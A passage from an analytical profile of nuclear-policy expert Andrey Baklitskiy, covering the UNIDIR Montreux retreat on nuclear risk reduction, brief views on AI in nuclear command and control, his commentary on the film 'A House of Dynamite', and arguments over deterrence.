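Because trust was low, participants recommended starting with easier subjects. They pointed out that the Russian and American coast guards still worked together to rescue fishermen in the Bering Sea. A nuclear equivalent might be talks among the firefighters who protect nuclear sites. The two countries had useful discussions on this almost two decades earlier, after wildfires approached the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Arzamas. The P5 might also agree that only a president or prime minister should have the final say over nuclear weapons.

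This advice resembles that in the article on "small steps" that Baklitskiy wrote with Bell and Tong Zhao in 2020. The retreat also showed the limits of this approach, since some governments refuse to discuss nuclear risks until the other side addresses their broader political and military concerns, and may see even a modest measure as a concession. The Russian experts argued that reducing nuclear risk ultimately requires governments to deal with the causes of their security disputes. For several other participants, that meant above all ending the war in Ukraine.

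One of the more concrete recommendations was that Russia and the United States keep to the limits of New START, which has since expired.

### Artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) comes up twice in the Montreux report. Participants named AI, cyber capabilities and conventional weapons among the technologies that blur the line between nuclear and non-nuclear forces. If a country without nuclear weapons can use such technologies to threaten another country's nuclear forces, or to help an ally's, it needs to take part in talks on nuclear risk. Near the end of the retreat, some experts suggested that further work on AI and nuclear weapons could build on the idea of responsible use, but they did not explain what that would require.

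Baklitskiy taught courses on emerging technologies in Moscow, but he does not appear to have published a developed position on AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and order launches. Others have argued about it in detail. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) cited the November 2024 agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden that AI must never replace human judgement in a decision to launch. Baklitskiy is also on the advisory board of a project by International Student/Young Pugwash (ISYP), a network of students and young professionals. For ISYP's *The Third Nuclear Age* (January 2026), its members interviewed 30 specialists and officials, who identified AI in command and control as particularly destabilising. The report does not attribute that judgement to its advisers.

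### "There is dynamite in our walls"

Baklitskiy gave his own views in *Dynamite makes a poor building material*, a November 2025 UNIDIR commentary on *A House of Dynamite*, Kathryn Bigelow's film about the American government's response to a nuclear attack. In the film, a single missile of unknown origin is heading for the United States, and officials have 18 minutes to decide what to do.

Some nuclear specialists had criticised the film sharply, and the Pentagon had objected to its portrayal of missile defence. Baklitskiy accepted several of the technical complaints but did not think they mattered much. For example, the United States might have done slightly better by firing four or more interceptors at the missile instead of two, but a few more missiles with modern countermeasures would probably have cancelled out the improvement. He had already pointed to the interceptors' poor test record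 in his 2021 article.

He also agreed that the president in the film was under no immediate military pressure to retaliate, since the country's command system was still working. But the political and psychological pressure could be enormous. One character argues that doing nothing would look weak and invite more attacks, and Baklitskiy found this all too believable given how governments now talk about credibility and resolve. He added that many other nuclear-armed states lack good early warning systems and might learn of an attack only when the missile hit.

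From this he argued more broadly that deterrence seems intuitive and reliable until it fails, and then every option is catastrophic. The officials in the film follow their procedures and still cannot save the city. In his account, people developed deterrence while trying to fit politics to the nuclear technology they already had. Nobody had the strategy in mind when building the first atomic bomb, and nobody in 1945 foresaw nine nuclear-armed states or missiles that cross oceans in minutes. He concluded that governments have created a force "capable of killing us all" and are only managing that risk.

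Baklitskiy acknowledged that the arrangement "has worked so far". He also mentioned the opposing views that keeping the dynamite is worthwhile because it deters others, and that a country with the right strategy could survive or even win a nuclear war. He did not examine either in any detail.

A defender of deterrence could accept most of his argument and still support keeping nuclear weapons. The French experts at Montreux thought that a credible deterrent discourages war as well as nuclear use, and they wanted risk reduction alongside it. On this view, the danger of a nuclear disaster has to be weighed against the danger of large wars between major powers that no longer fear nuclear retaliation. The film cannot be used to make that comparison, because it begins after deterrence has failed. The history of deterrence does not settle the matter either, since a policy can be useful even if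 nobody designed it.

Baklitskiy's interview with PIR Center nine months earlier suggests how he might reply. He said there was no final answer to whether, or how, nuclear deterrence works. Fortunately, nobody can test this by experiment, so people often choose the theory that appeals to them. The lack of a test weakens the claim that deterrence has kept the peace, because the absence of nuclear war could have other causes, including luck. It also prevents him from showing that the world would be safer without deterrence. His stronger point is that governments should not treat an unproven theory as a guarantee when the consequences of being wrong are so serious.

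He called the film a wake-up call and complained that governments were planning to add more dynamite instead of removing it. He did not set out a plan for removing it in the commentary, though he had published detailed negotiating plans in 2020.

### Work since the Montreux report

In February 2025 Baklitskiy said that a companion report on how non-nuclear states see nuclear risks was forthcoming. UNIDIR had held an event on their views in 2023, in the same series as the Montreux retreat. The report would fill a gap, because countries without nuclear weapons would also suffer from a nuclear war and may have different priorities. As of May 2026, it was not listed in UNIDIR's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the programme's list of publications.

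Opatowski (2026) published a related reference work on her own that April. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* sorts governments' official proposals into eight categories and lists more than 100 documents. Readers can use it to compare what governments have formally proposed, but it does not replace a study of what non-nuclear states fear.

Baklitskiy was on a panel in Vienna that discussed whether risk reduction brings disarmament any closer, which some people doubt, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a notice from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The organisers also complained that people seemed to have forgotten the hotlines and notification agreements that Russia and the United States already had. UNIDIR states in its notice for *Nuclear risk reduction at the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026), an event held before that year's NPT Review Conference, that risk reduction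 is not a substitute for disarmament.

Baklitskiy has kept ties with earlier colleagues through the Deep Cuts Commission and the PIR Center's Advisory Board. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, a Philadelphia think tank, has a contributor page for him, but it contains only a biography.

His most recent known contribution at UNIDIR was commenting on a study of unilateral initiatives, steps that a government takes without waiting for a negotiated agreement. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, published by Sarah Bidgood and Revill in August 2026, thanks him and Zhao, among others, for their comments. Bidgood had worked with him in 2020 on the plan for four parallel sets of talks.
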